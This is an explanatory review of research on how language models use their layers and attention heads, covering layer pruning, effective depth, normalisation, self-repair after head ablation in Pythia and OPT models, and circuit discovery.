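*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) describes experiments in which Lad and colleagues skipped single layers and swapped neighbouring ones. The models were sensitive to changes in the first and last layers and robust to changes in between. Swapping, unlike skipping, tests whether the order of the layers matters. If layer 20 needed the output of layer 19, running them in the opposite order should do serious damage. It usually doesn't, which suggests that neighbouring middle layers work largely independently, though they could still be doing different things. Lad and colleagues divide the layers into four stages, in which a model assembles tokens into larger units, builds features, combines candidate predictions and sharpens the result.

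The position of the removable layers varies by model. *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared the inputs to every pair of layers in five models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average cosine similarity was about 0.45, and mainly nearby layers had similar inputs. The average was about 0.62 in Qwen3-8B and 0.64 in Qwen3-14B, and the similarity extended across the whole stack of layers. The paper notes that two layers with similar inputs can have different functions.

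The position of the removed layers also varies with the method. Yun and colleagues compared their method with two earlier ones, SLEB and Shortened LLaMA, on Llama-3.1-8B. Each method removed 7 of the 32 layers, without retraining.

| Method | Layers removed | Average perplexity | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 8.5 | 67.8% |
| SLEB | 10–12, 19, 24–26 | 679 | 44.9% |
| Shortened LLaMA | 8–12, 25, 26 | 18.6 | 49.4% |
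| Yun and colleagues | 10, 22–27 | 42.0 | 57.2% |

The lowest perplexity and the highest accuracy came from different sets of layers. In Qwen3-8B, the sets chosen by Shortened LLaMA and by Yun and colleagues shared only one layer out of seven. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that what counts as redundant depends on the search objective. The sample of text seems to matter less, since Yun and colleagues' method picked the same layers in both models from samples of different sizes and from two different collections of text.

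Removing any of these sets of layers made the model considerably worse. Even with Shortened LLaMA, perplexity more than doubled, a rise in loss of roughly 0.8. SparseGPT removed half the weights of OPT-6.7B and raised the loss by only 0.06. The two models differ in age and training, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the spare weights in a model this size are scattered across its layers rather than grouped into whole spare layers.

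*Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* reports that most of the removable layers come early in three models that reconstruct 3D scenes from images, so a transformer's spare layers are not always towards the end.

### What the second half of the stack computes

Csordás and colleagues wanted to know whether later layers build on the results of earlier ones. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and in most experiments used ten problems from GSM8K. They ran each problem once normally and once with a layer s skipped, then measured how much the skip changed the output of each later layer l:

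effect of s on l = ‖c − c′‖ / ‖c‖

Here c is the vector that layer l normally adds to the stream, and c′ is the vector it adds when layer s is skipped. Skipping a layer in the first half changed the later layers' outputs a lot. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less, yet it affected the model's prediction about as much. So the late layers matter for the prediction, but they contribute mostly independently of one another.

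In a second version of the experiment, the researchers skipped a layer only for tokens up to some position in the text and measured the effect on later tokens. If a layer computes a useful intermediate result, attention heads at later tokens should be able to use it. Skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect on later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. Some decline is inevitable, because information added by a late layer can reach only the few layers above it. But that would make the effect fade gradually, whereas it dropped around the middle.

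The logit lens shows the same change. It applies the model's output matrix to the residual stream after an intermediate layer, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. These early predictions converged quickly on the final one from around the middle layer onward. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the layers mainly refines the probabilities for the next token.

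That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the idea that deep layers are for reasoning. If a model solved problems by combining intermediate results, it should use its late layers more on problems with more steps. Csordás and colleagues looked for this in maths problems of rising difficulty and in questions that chain together several facts, and found no sign of it. Deleting late layers may hurt GSM8K scores simply because maths needs precise predictions. One wrong digit can ruin a maths answer, whereas a slightly worse choice of word in a written argument rarely changes which of four options the model picks.

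The transformer architecture itself doesn't seem to cause the limit. Csordás and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on only maths problems, and these did use more of their layers for the later steps of a calculation.

One study compared Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 28 layers, with Qwen2.5-14B, which has 48, by fitting a linear map for every pair of layers to predict the larger model's residual stream from the smaller model's. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, so a layer halfway up one model matched a layer halfway up the other. The larger model therefore looks like a stretched version of the smaller one. If it had started with the same steps as the smaller model and then added new ones, its first 28 layers should have matched the smaller model's one for one, and the rest should have been hard to predict.

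This is good evidence about the order in which the two models do things, but weaker evidence that they do the same things. The 1.5B model has a width of 1,536 and the 14B model 5,120, so a linear map from the smaller model to the larger can reproduce at most 1,536 of the 5,120 dimensions. Any features that exist only in the remaining dimensions would add to the error without changing the pattern of best matches.

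### Effective depth at different sizes

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, measure where refinement begins. Effective depth is the number of layers up to that point, and the effective depth ratio is that number divided by the model's total number of layers.

They located the point in several ways. One uses the cosine similarity between what a layer adds and what the stream already contains. The similarity is negative when the layer partly erases the existing content and positive when it strengthens that content. In these models it is mostly negative before the middle and positive after it, and the effective depth is where the sign changes. Another method uses the logit lens to find where the distance between the early and final predictions falls below half its maximum. The table gives the results for the Qwen2.5 base models on HellaSwag.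 The last two columns follow from the ratios.

| Model | Layers | Ratio by cosine similarity | Ratio by logit lens | Layers left after the cosine point | Layers left after the logit-lens point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 11 | 7 |
| 7B | 28 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 11 | 4 |
| 14B | 48 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 20 | 7 |
| 32B | 64 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 20 | 3 |

Hu and colleagues conclude from the cosine column that the ratio is stable, so larger models contain a growing number of layers that don't help to build features. The evidence is thin. The table covers only three depths, because the 1.5B and 7B models have the same depth. The number of layers after the cosine point grows from 11 to 20 when depth increases from 28 to 48 layers, but it stays at 20 when depth increases to 64, because all 16 additional layers come before the point.

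The logit-lens ratio rises somewhat with model size. A third measure, based on the overlap between the five most likely tokens in the early and final predictions, also rises, from 0.86 to 0.97. By the logit lens, the final stretch is 3 to 7 layers long at every size, so nearly all the layers that a deeper model adds come before its prediction has taken shape.

Another weakness of the comparison is that the 1.5B and 7B base models are specialised for maths, while the two larger ones are general. This probably matters little, because the general models trained to follow instructions give similar cosine ratios, at 0.61, 0.64, 0.58 and 0.69. A more serious weakness is that the measures are unstable. When Hu and colleagues switched from HellaSwag to GSM8K, the cosine ratio of the 7B base model fell from 0.61 to 0.43. They acknowledge that their measures, especially those based on the logit lens,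 are somewhat unstable.

They found no consistent increase in effective depth on harder problems or in models trained to write long chains of reasoning. This agrees with what Csordás and colleagues found in Llama.

### Whether normalisation weakens the late layers

Late layers may have little influence because of how transformers are built. Most current language models use Pre-LN, in which the model rescales the stream to a standard length before each attention or MLP component processes it, but adds the component's output to the unscaled stream. The stream gets longer as outputs accumulate, so an output of a given size changes its direction less. Adding a vector of length 1 at right angles to the stream turns it by 45 degrees if the stream has length 1, but by less than 6 degrees if it has length 10. Csordás and colleagues note that training could make up for this with larger weights in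 the late layers, but most developers use weight decay, which penalises large weights.

Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, tested an alternative called KEEL, which rescales the stream itself after every addition. They trained Pre-LN and KEEL models with 32 to 512 layers, each on 250 billion tokens of text.

| Layers | Pre-LN, average score | KEEL, average score | Pre-LN, GSM8K | KEEL, GSM8K |
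|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 37.9 | 39.6 | 9.6 | 12.9 |
| 64 | 45.3 | 46.5 | 22.4 | 28.0 |
| 256 | 54.3 | 58.1 | 45.6 | 49.8 |
| 512 | 57.9 | 60.9 | 49.8 | 58.6 |

Both designs kept improving with depth, and KEEL's lead over Pre-LN was larger in the two deepest pairs. If a different arrangement of the same components performs better with 256 layers, then part of the weakness of late layers comes from Pre-LN and isn't an inevitable result of size. But the scores don't show what KEEL's extra layers compute. At 512 layers, the Pre-LN model also trained at a lower learning rate than KEEL because it became unstable at the higher one.

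The deeper models in this table also have more parameters. In a separate test, Chen and Wei compared two Pre-LN models with 3 billion parameters each, one with 256 layers and the other with 64 layers and twice the width. The wide model reached a lower training loss, and their average scores were nearly equal, but the deep model did better on GSM8K and MMLU. So even with Pre-LN, depth seems to contribute something to these tasks that width does not at the same parameter count, and a loss-based measure of redundancy would not show this.

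### Three accounts of what depth adds

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways in which additional layers could lower the loss.

If layers work by composition, each one builds on the results of the one before, and a deeper model reaches more abstract features. Early layers should then be much the same in shallow and deep models, with new kinds of processing in the later layers of deep ones. If the stack works as smooth dynamics, the residual stream follows a continuous path from input to prediction, and each layer takes one step along it. More layers then mean smaller steps and a closer approximation. If the layers work as an ensemble, many of them each make a rough attempt at the same correction, and averaging partly cancels their errors.

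Liu and colleagues first measured the angle by which each layer turns the residual stream in Pythia models. The first and last layers turned it through large angles, and the middle layers through small and fairly equal ones. In Pythia-410M this held for 99.6 per cent of tokens. Most of the exceptions were the first tokens of documents, which the middle layers left almost unchanged. The average turn per middle layer was roughly inversely proportional to the model's depth. That counts against composition as the main explanation for what extra layers do, because adding new kinds of processing would not require the existing layers to take smaller steps. Successive updates were also only weakly correlated in direction, whereas steps along a smooth path should point in similar directions.

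They then split the size term of the Chinchilla formula into one term for width and one for depth:

loss = a / m^α + b / ℓ^β + c / D^γ + E

Here m is the width, ℓ the number of layers, D the number of training tokens and E the loss that no model can avoid, while the other letters are fitted constants. Liu and colleagues fitted the formula to about 200 models from the Chinchilla experiments. The depth exponent β was 1.2 ± 0.3, and the width exponent was 0.98 ± 0.08. If β is 1, doubling the number of layers halves the depth term. They based the form of the formula on earlier findings and did not derive it. It fits well, with an average error of 0.4 per cent, but a formula with seven free constants is flexible enough to fit many patterns.

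An exponent of 1 is what averaging predicts. Suppose that the stream needs a correction T, and that each of n layers supplies its share of it with some error, so that layer i adds (T + eᵢ)/n. The total is

T + (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ)/n

and the expected squared error is the average value of

(e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ)² / n²

Multiplying out the square gives n terms of the form eᵢ² and many cross terms of the form eᵢeⱼ. If the errors are independent and average zero, the cross terms are as often positive as negative and cancel on average. The n squared terms each have the average value σ², which leaves

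expected squared error = nσ² / n² = σ² / n

Near its minimum, the loss rises with the square of the error in the final stream, so it also falls as 1/n. This assumes the errors are independent. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the squared error is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n), which never falls below ρσ² however many layers the model has.

If the layers followed smooth dynamics, the fall would be steeper. Each of the n layers would approximate a short piece of a smooth curve by a single step, with an error proportional to 1/n². If these errors are independent, they add up to about √n × 1/n², so the square of the total error is proportional to 1/n³.

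Liu and colleagues checked both predictions in a toy model, a stack of MLPs without attention. They trained "student" networks with 6 to 48 layers to reproduce the outputs of a 128-layer "teacher" network. When every teacher layer had the same weights, the teacher's stream followed a smooth path, and the students' depth exponent rose from about 1 early in training to about 3 at the end. When the teacher's layers had independent random weights, its stream had no smooth path and the exponent stayed close to 1. The students' layers then made small, even and nearly uncorrelated updates, much like the middle layers of Pythia.

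The fitted exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3 is far from 3, so Liu and colleagues favour averaging. But the toy model also gave an exponent near 1 for smooth dynamics when training was incomplete, and training was especially slow when the teacher's outputs put most of the probability on a few options. Real language models often have to make predictions of that kind, and developers rarely train them until the loss stops falling, so the exponent can't rule out smooth dynamics. The weak correlation between successive updates is better evidence against smooth dynamics.

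### Whether averaging layers are redundant

If averaging is the right account, the middle layers are redundant in some senses and not in others.

Removing any one of the extra layers does little harm. If 80 layers share a correction, deleting one and rescaling the rest raises the averaged error from σ²/80 to σ²/79, about 1.3 per cent. Deleting 40 doubles it. Without rescaling, the remaining 40 layers also supply only half of the correction. A little retraining can restore the missing half, but not the error cancellation that the deleted layers provided. This would explain why, in Gromov and colleagues' experiments, healing reverses most of the increase in loss but leaves a remainder that grows with every layer removed.

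These layers are not spare by the stricter test, which compares a pruned model with an intact one of the same remaining size. After an 80-layer model loses 40 layers and is rescaled, its averaged error is σ²/40, the same as that of a model built with 40 layers. The deleted layers were therefore reducing the error as much as adding 40 layers to the smaller model would.

The extra layers are not duplicates either, at least in their outputs. Suppose two layers make the same correction T on average, and each adds an error with squared length σ². The cosine similarity of their outputs is then ‖T‖² / (‖T‖² + σ²). If that is only 0.1, the squared length of the error is nine times that of the shared correction, and the outputs would look almost unrelated. One layer should still be able to replace the other, because their average correction is the same. The robustness of middle layers to swapping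 is consistent with that, but Liu and colleagues did not test whether one layer can replace another.

Liu and colleagues suggest that layers may form groups with different functions, with averaging inside each group rather than over the whole stack. They illustrate this with Pythia-12B and the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown". They corrupted the name of the building so that the model no longer answered "Seattle", then restored the stream from a normal run at one layer and one token at a time. Restoring it helped in an earlier group of layers at the tokens of the name, where the model seems to retrieve facts about the building, and in a later group that extracts the city. Within each group, the benefit varied from layer to layer, and no single layer was responsible. Later groups could therefore still build on the results of earlier ones. If the number of groups stays about the same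 as models get deeper, the added layers make each group larger and its result more precise, without adding new steps.

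## How models of different sizes respond to the loss of attention heads

Larger Llama models tolerate losing a layer's whole attention component better than smaller ones do. Removing individual heads is a finer test, and it also lets researchers measure self-repair, in which the rest of the model compensates for the missing head. If the amount of self-repair varies with model size, ablation will distort comparisons of how much large and small models depend on their heads.

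### Early studies of removable heads

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, zeroed one head at a time in two early transformers, a translation model and BERT, which fills in missing words. Removing a head made a statistically significant difference to translation quality for only 8 of the 96 heads in the part of the translation model that reads the source sentence, and in four of those cases the translations improved. They could also cut any one layer of BERT down to a single head without a significant loss.

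"Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?" ranked the attention heads across all layers of a translation model and of BERT by estimated importance, then removed the least important first. Performance dropped sharply after about 20 per cent of the heads were removed from the translation model and 40 per cent from BERT. The paper repeated the test throughout the training of a smaller translation model. Early on, the heads were about equally important, and a group of dispensable ones appeared only later, so too little training can't explain why that model had heads to spare.

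Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed far more heads by training the model further as they removed them. They gave each of 48 heads in an English–Russian translation model a gate and added a training penalty for every open gate. The model kept 10 heads and lost only 0.15 points of BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Heads with a recognisable function, such as attending to the neighbouring word or linking a verb to its object, were removed last. In preliminary experiments, models trained from scratch with equally few heads did slightly worse, so the extra heads may help more during training than afterwards.

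*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) describes a toy attention model with H heads and data with F hidden features. About H − F of the heads are surplus and can be removed, leaving one per feature. If language models worked this way, the number of heads left after pruning would roughly equal the number of functions that attention has to perform. But self-repair complicates this count, because a head can seem dispensable even when it performs one of these functions.

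### Direct and total effects

A head's direct effect is its own contribution to a token's logit, and its total effect is the full change in that logit when researchers ablate the head. One would expect the total effect to be larger, since ablation should also disrupt later parts of the model.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated attention layers one at a time in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family and found that, for most layers, later layers partly made up for the loss. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on a different prompt. In one example, after they ablated the attention in layer 18, the attention in layer 20 contributed much more to the answer. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster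 that grew new heads. Some late MLPs, which had been lowering the leading token's logit, also lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

Researchers who had seen similar backups in GPT-2 suspected that dropout caused them. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which might lead the network to develop backups. But McGrath and colleagues found backups in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general cause.

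Kadem and Zheng point out that a standard test of explanations for a model's behaviour assumes that removing part A has the same effect whether or not part B is present, which is not true when the model self-repairs.

### Repair without spare parts

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair in ordinary text, ablating one head at a time. They define it as

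self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for many late heads in models of several sizes and families. It was incomplete on average and very noisy. For the same head, it restored almost nothing on some tokens and more than the head's whole contribution on others. They plot the results for GPT-2 Medium, Pythia-410M and Llama-7B separately but did not measure a trend with size. These three models also differ in training data and design.

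Some of the repair has a purely arithmetical cause. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and everything still in the stream counts for more. For a head with no later layers to influence, the result is

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

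If the original logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, removing the head changes the logit by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so normalisation makes up for more than a third of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that it typically restores about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect. This figure is only a rough guide, because they kept only the 2 per cent of tokens on which each head mattered most and limited the result for each token to between 0 and 100 per cent.

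Erasure is another cause of repair. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit, and a later neuron responds to the head's output by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The definition above counts the remaining 0.7 as repair, although no other part of the model has taken over the head's function.

Attention heads can compensate for the loss of other heads, as McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) showed in *Copy Suppression*. Given "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers of GPT-2 small favour "love" as the next word because it has just appeared. A head in a later layer detects this prediction, attends back to "love" in the prompt and lowers that word's score, which makes "war" more likely. They call this copy suppression. If an ablation removes the heads that were promoting "love", the suppressing head lowers the score by less.

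In the task about John and Mary, two copy-suppression heads accounted for 39 per cent of the self-repair by later heads after the three main heads that copy the name to the output were ablated. Backup heads respond for a different reason. They normally attend less to a name that earlier heads have already copied. Without those earlier heads, they attend to it more and copy it themselves.

Of these responses, only that of the backup heads is evidence that one part of a model can replace another. Normalisation, erasure and copy suppression reduce the harm from losing a head even if no other part can do what that head did.

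Rushing and Nanda suggest that many heads might be able to do a given task, with the earliest one doing it and later ones leaving it alone once it is done. Backup heads may therefore not be dedicated spares. As some evidence for this, they found heads that contribute less when their own output is added to their input. But they note that models don't seem to compensate for the loss of some basic heads, including the induction heads that continue repeated patterns.

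### Finding inactive backups

A backup that does nothing until another head fails is hard to find. Gong and colleagues show why with a constructed example, in which the score of the answer is

score = q + (1 − q) × b

Here q is 1 while the main heads are working and 0 once they are gone, and b is the activity of the backup, which is 1 unless someone ablates it. While q is 1, changing b has no effect on the score, so neither single ablation nor gradient methods can distinguish the backup from an irrelevant head. When q is 0, the whole score depends on b.

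Their method, conditional co-ablation, therefore tests each head twice:

growth = effect of ablating the head after removing the main heads − effect of ablating it in the intact model

Heads that matter equally in both conditions get a score of zero, while backup heads get a high score. The method needs only about two runs of the model per candidate head, but the researcher must already know which heads are the main ones.

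Gong and colleagues tested the method on the eight known backups in GPT-2 small. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed three unrelated heads that did similar damage at a similar depth, the figure fell to 40 per cent. The method was therefore detecting a response to the loss of the heads originally removed. Fixing the normalisation at its original value raised the figure from 94 to 98 per cent, so normalisation didn't explain why the backups stood out.

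They also applied the method to induction heads in eight other models with 160 million to 8 billion parameters. In every model, after they removed the main induction heads, removing the ten heads that the method selected did more harm than removing ten random ones. The harm was 1.9 times as great in Pythia 160M, 6.6 times in Pythia 410M and 5.0 times in Pythia 1.4B. These ratios don't rise or fall steadily with model size, and they depend partly on how much harm the random removals do.

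### Repair at six model sizes

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, compared self-repair in six Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same name task. They measured the correct name's lead over the repeated name, in logits. The intact models all get at least 99 per cent of the prompts right, with average leads between 3.95 and 5.05. A given drop in the lead therefore means roughly the same thing at each size, unlike a given rise in overall loss.

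The researchers first looked for retrieval heads, which find the right name in the text and raise its score. They then zeroed the retrieval heads with the largest direct effects until those heads' combined contribution had fallen by about 0.8 logits. In some models, they only weakened the last head on the list. They chose the heads and the strength of the ablation on 1,000 prompts and measured the results on 2,000 new ones.

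The harm to the output can be broken down as

H = D − R − B − N

- D, the deficit, is the direct contribution that the ablated heads have lost.
- R is the release of suppression, or how much less the copy-suppression heads subtract from the correct name's lead.
- B is the net change in the direct contributions of all other heads and MLPs.
- N is the effect of the change in final normalisation.
- H is how much the correct name's lead falls.

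The equation holds by definition, because the score is a sum of contributions apart from the effect of normalisation. For the 12B model, with the attention and MLP parts of B in brackets, it gives

0.851 − 0.076 − (0.071 + 0.073) − 0.049 ≈ 0.58

and for the 410M model

0.797 − 0.583 − (0.171 − 0.010) − 0.120 ≈ −0.07

The smaller model more than makes up for its deficit, ending with a slightly larger lead than before, while the larger model makes up for only about a third of its own. The last column in the table is calculated from the others.

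| Model | Deficit D | Release R | B, attention | B, MLPs | Normalisation N | Harm H | H as share of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.797 | 0.583 | 0.171 | −0.010 | 0.120 | −0.067 | −8% |
| 1B | 0.795 | −0.045 | 1.106 | −0.085 | 0.045 | −0.226 | −28% |
| 1.4B | 0.756 | 0.003 | 0.754 | −0.002 | 0.028 | −0.027 | −4% |
| 2.8B | 0.888 | 0.167 | 0.093 | 0.087 | 0.065 | 0.476 | 54% |
| 6.9B | 0.829 | 0.106 | 0.068 | 0.085 | 0.009 | 0.561 | 68% |
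| 12B | 0.851 | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.073 | 0.049 | 0.581 | 68% |

The three smaller Pythia models repair everything, while the three larger ones repair between a third and a half, so the change with size looks abrupt rather than gradual. However, the smaller models have at most 24 layers and 384 heads, while the larger ones have at least 32 layers and 1,024 heads. These results therefore can't separate the effect of parameter count from that of depth or the number of heads.

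### Why the smaller models repair more

Gupta and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that the 410M model has more suppression to remove. When the model is intact, its copy-suppression heads subtract about 1.1 logits, or 25 per cent of the correct name's final lead. Those in the 12B model subtract only about 0.2 logits, or 5 per cent.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that smaller models overshoot and then correct themselves, while larger models form the answer more accurately and need less correction. They used the logit lens to read the prediction after each layer. In the four smaller models, the correct name's lead rose above its final value and then fell back, while in the 6.9B and 12B models it was largest at the output. Across training checkpoints, the size of the overshoot and the strength of suppression broadly developed together, which is consistent with the idea but doesn't establish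 a cause. The overshoot also depends on what the correct name is compared with. When they measured the correct name against the average of all other tokens, the average lead peaked at the output in all six models.

The second reason is that other attention heads compensate more effectively in the smaller models. After the release of suppression, the remaining deficit was 0.214 logits at 410M and 0.775 logits at 12B. The net attention response made up about 80 per cent of this deficit at 410M and about 9 per cent at 12B.

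R is close to zero at 1B and 1.4B, so suppression seems to play no part in those models, but R measures only the suppression a model released, which can be less than what was available. Gupta and colleagues tested this by freezing heads, which means holding their output at its value from the intact run while later parts of the model respond freely. For each model, they froze the smallest group of backup heads that accounted for 90 per cent of the positive attention response, and then the copy-suppression heads as well. The last column of the next table, calculated from the harm figures, gives the share of the harm that these responses prevented.

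| Model | Backup heads frozen | Harm, nothing frozen | Harm, backups frozen | Harm, backups and suppression frozen | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 9 | −0.067 | 0.078 | 0.728 | 109% |
| 1B | 1 | −0.226 | −0.125 | 0.815 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 14 | −0.027 | 0.354 | 0.464 | 106% |
| 2.8B | 19 | 0.476 | 1.316 | 1.770 | 73% |
| 6.9B | 32 | 0.561 | 0.675 | 0.905 | 38% |
| 12B | 34 | 0.581 | 0.878 | 1.018 | 43% |

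In the 1B model, one backup head supplies nearly all of the positive attention response, yet freezing it adds only 0.10 logits of harm. Freezing the copy-suppression heads too adds another 0.94. This is probably because the backup head normally restores the name's score so fully that suppression continues as before, whereas when it is frozen, the score stays low and the suppression heads suppress the name less. The reduced suppression would then compensate for the missing backup, much as one head can replace another at an OR gate.

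The 12B model still has backups that protect the answer. Its net attention response is only 0.07 logits, but freezing 34 responding heads adds about 0.30 logits of harm. Part of the difference comes from those heads' effect on later parts of the model. Some heads may also help while others do harm, so that their contributions mostly cancel in the total, but Gupta and colleagues have not tested that explanation.

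In the three largest models, freezing both groups raises the harm above the deficit, D, because D leaves out the information that the ablated heads were supplying to later parts. The 2.8B model prevents 73 per cent of the harm measured with both groups frozen, so the fall in repair with size appears more gradual than in the first table. The three smaller models still prevent a considerably larger share.

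### Quantization, pruning and a second family

Ablation is a cruder form of damage than most compression, so Gupta and colleagues repeated the comparison with other kinds of damage. They rounded the weights of the top retrieval heads to 4 bits, aiming for a deficit of 0.5 logits. The share of the deficit that reached the output rose from 55 per cent at 410M parameters to 91 per cent at 12B, with some variation in between. In the OPT family, it rose from 41 per cent at 125M to 98 per cent at 6.7B.

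In two of the Pythia models, rounding attention heads never reduced their contribution by the intended 0.5 logits. The 2.8B model fell short even with 170 heads rounded, and the 1.4B model fell short even at its largest reduction, which came from rounding 40 heads. The percentages for different models were therefore measured at unequal reductions.

In the pruning test, the researchers zeroed half of all the heads in each model but never the copy-suppression heads. They drew up to 200,000 random selections and kept the three that removed the most of the ten main retrieval heads. With these three selections, repair fell as models grew but stayed positive. With random selections that weren't filtered this way, repair stayed near zero and showed no steady trend. Pruning half the heads can also remove backup heads, so weak repair in this test doesn't necessarily mean that the intact model had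 few of them.

The ablation results for OPT support only part of the argument. At a deficit of 0.5 logits, the release of suppression offset progressively less of the damage across four model sizes, and at 6.7B it slightly increased the damage. But when Gupta and colleagues removed growing numbers of retrieval heads without matching the damage between models, OPT-6.7B and OPT-125M both still repaired a substantial part of it. Total repair can therefore persist even when the release of suppression contributes less.

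### Other differences between the models

All of these results come from one task, which uses short sentences built from 30 templates. The right answer is always a name in the text. A model might respond quite differently to damage that affects its recall of facts or its arithmetic. Rushing and Nanda found that repair varies greatly from token to token, which is a reason not to generalise from one kind of prompt.

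The study also used only one training run per size. Gupta and colleagues give error ranges, but these show how much the results vary between prompts, not how much two 410M models trained from different random starting weights would differ. Another run might give a different result for the 1B model, for example, where one head does nearly all the backup work.

Pythia's larger models also had less training per parameter. If suppression and backups develop late in training, the larger models may have had less chance to form them. Comparing the larger models with an early checkpoint of the 410M model would be fairer. Gupta and colleagues measured suppression at step 5,000, but they measured repair only in the finished models.

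The number of retrieval heads ranges from 27 in the 1B model to 389 in the 12B model. As a share of all heads, it is far steadier:

| Model | Retrieval heads | All heads | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 98 | 384 | 26% |
| 1B | 27 | 128 | 21% |
| 1.4B | 105 | 384 | 27% |
| 2.8B | 283 | 1,024 | 28% |
| 6.9B | 266 | 1,024 | 26% |
| 12B | 389 | 1,440 | 27% |

The threshold for classifying a head as a retrieval head is low, so many of these heads may contribute little. The analysis uses exactly two copy-suppression heads in every model. If the 12B model spreads suppression over more heads, some of the release from suppression would count towards B instead of R. That could change the explanation for the weaker repair, but it would not change H, which the researchers measure at the output.

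### Weaker repair and greater tolerance of pruning

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* can be reconciled with the finding that larger models usually withstand pruning better, because the two results concern different stages. Pruning first reduces what some parts of the model contribute, and self-repair then determines how much of that loss reaches the output. Gupta and colleagues held the initial loss fixed so that they could compare self-repair. A larger model can be worse at self-repair and still suffer less harm overall if the same degree of pruning does less initial damage.

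As an invented example, suppose that pruning half of the weights reduces the contribution of the retrieval heads by 2 logits in a small model and 0.4 in a large one. If 20 per cent of that loss reaches the output in the small model and 70 per cent in the large one, the final loss is 0.4 logits in the small model and 0.28 in the large one. The initial damage can indeed be small, since it was difficult to produce a 0.5-logit deficit in the 2.8B model by rounding 170 heads.

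Compensation might be smaller in large models because, if many heads each add a little to the answer, a model can lose a few without needing repair. Fixing the deficit D removes this advantage from the comparison, because the researchers keep ablating heads until the model reaches it. Methods such as SparseGPT also adjust the remaining weights, so much of the compensation happens before the pruned model runs.

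Strong self-repair can occur without spare capacity. Much of the 410M model's repair comes from the release of suppression that had been lowering the right answer's score. The 12B model has less of this suppression to release, but that doesn't make it less redundant, in the sense of having parts that can be removed or substituted.

A pruned model could also lose much of a single ability while its overall loss barely changes. If only one token in a thousand depends on retrieving a name, raising the loss on those tokens by 1 raises the average by just 0.001. Gupta and colleagues leave open whether weaker repair causes such uneven damage when developers compress whole models. Researchers could test this by pruning each Pythia model with a method such as SparseGPT, then measuring both the deficit in its retrieval heads and the harm at the output.

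## How many components carry out one behaviour

Ablating heads shows what a model can do without, while circuit discovery looks for the smallest set of components that can still produce one behaviour when the rest of the model is corrupted. The size of that set is a measure of structural complexity. By itself, it is weak evidence about redundancy, because the components outside the set may be backups or may be doing something else.

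### How a search finds a circuit

The search treats the model as a network of heads and MLPs, with a connection from each part to every later part that can read its output from the residual stream. To test a connection, a researcher runs the model on a normal sentence and on a corrupted one. In the store example, Mary gives the drink in the corrupted sentence, so the right answer becomes "John". The researcher then gives the receiving part the sending part's output from the corrupted run, leaves the rest of the normal run alone, and measures how much the lead of "Mary" over "John" shrinks.

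This takes one run per connection, and Pythia-410M has about 80,000 connections. Most searches therefore estimate the effects from gradients:

score of a connection = (corrupted output − normal output) · average gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the lead changes as the receiving part's input changes, and a single backward pass computes it for every connection. A method called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the normal input. This helps to detect the two identical heads from the toy case, which are missed when the gradient is taken only at the normal input. Halfway between the two inputs, each head supplies 0.5 and the total reaches 1, the level needed for the right answer. Small changes in either head's output affect the lead only before that point, so each head gets an average gradient of 0.5 and the search finds both.

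The search then ranks the connections by the size of their scores, keeps the highest-ranked ones and corrupts the rest, to find the smallest set that preserves a fixed share of the model's performance. In the toy case it would stop after one head, so a circuit's size can undercount the parts able to help.

### Circuit size from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters

Tigges and colleagues made the first systematic comparison by model size. They used EAP-IG with a threshold of 80 per cent on six Pythia models and four tasks: picking the right name, matching a pronoun to a man's or woman's name, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

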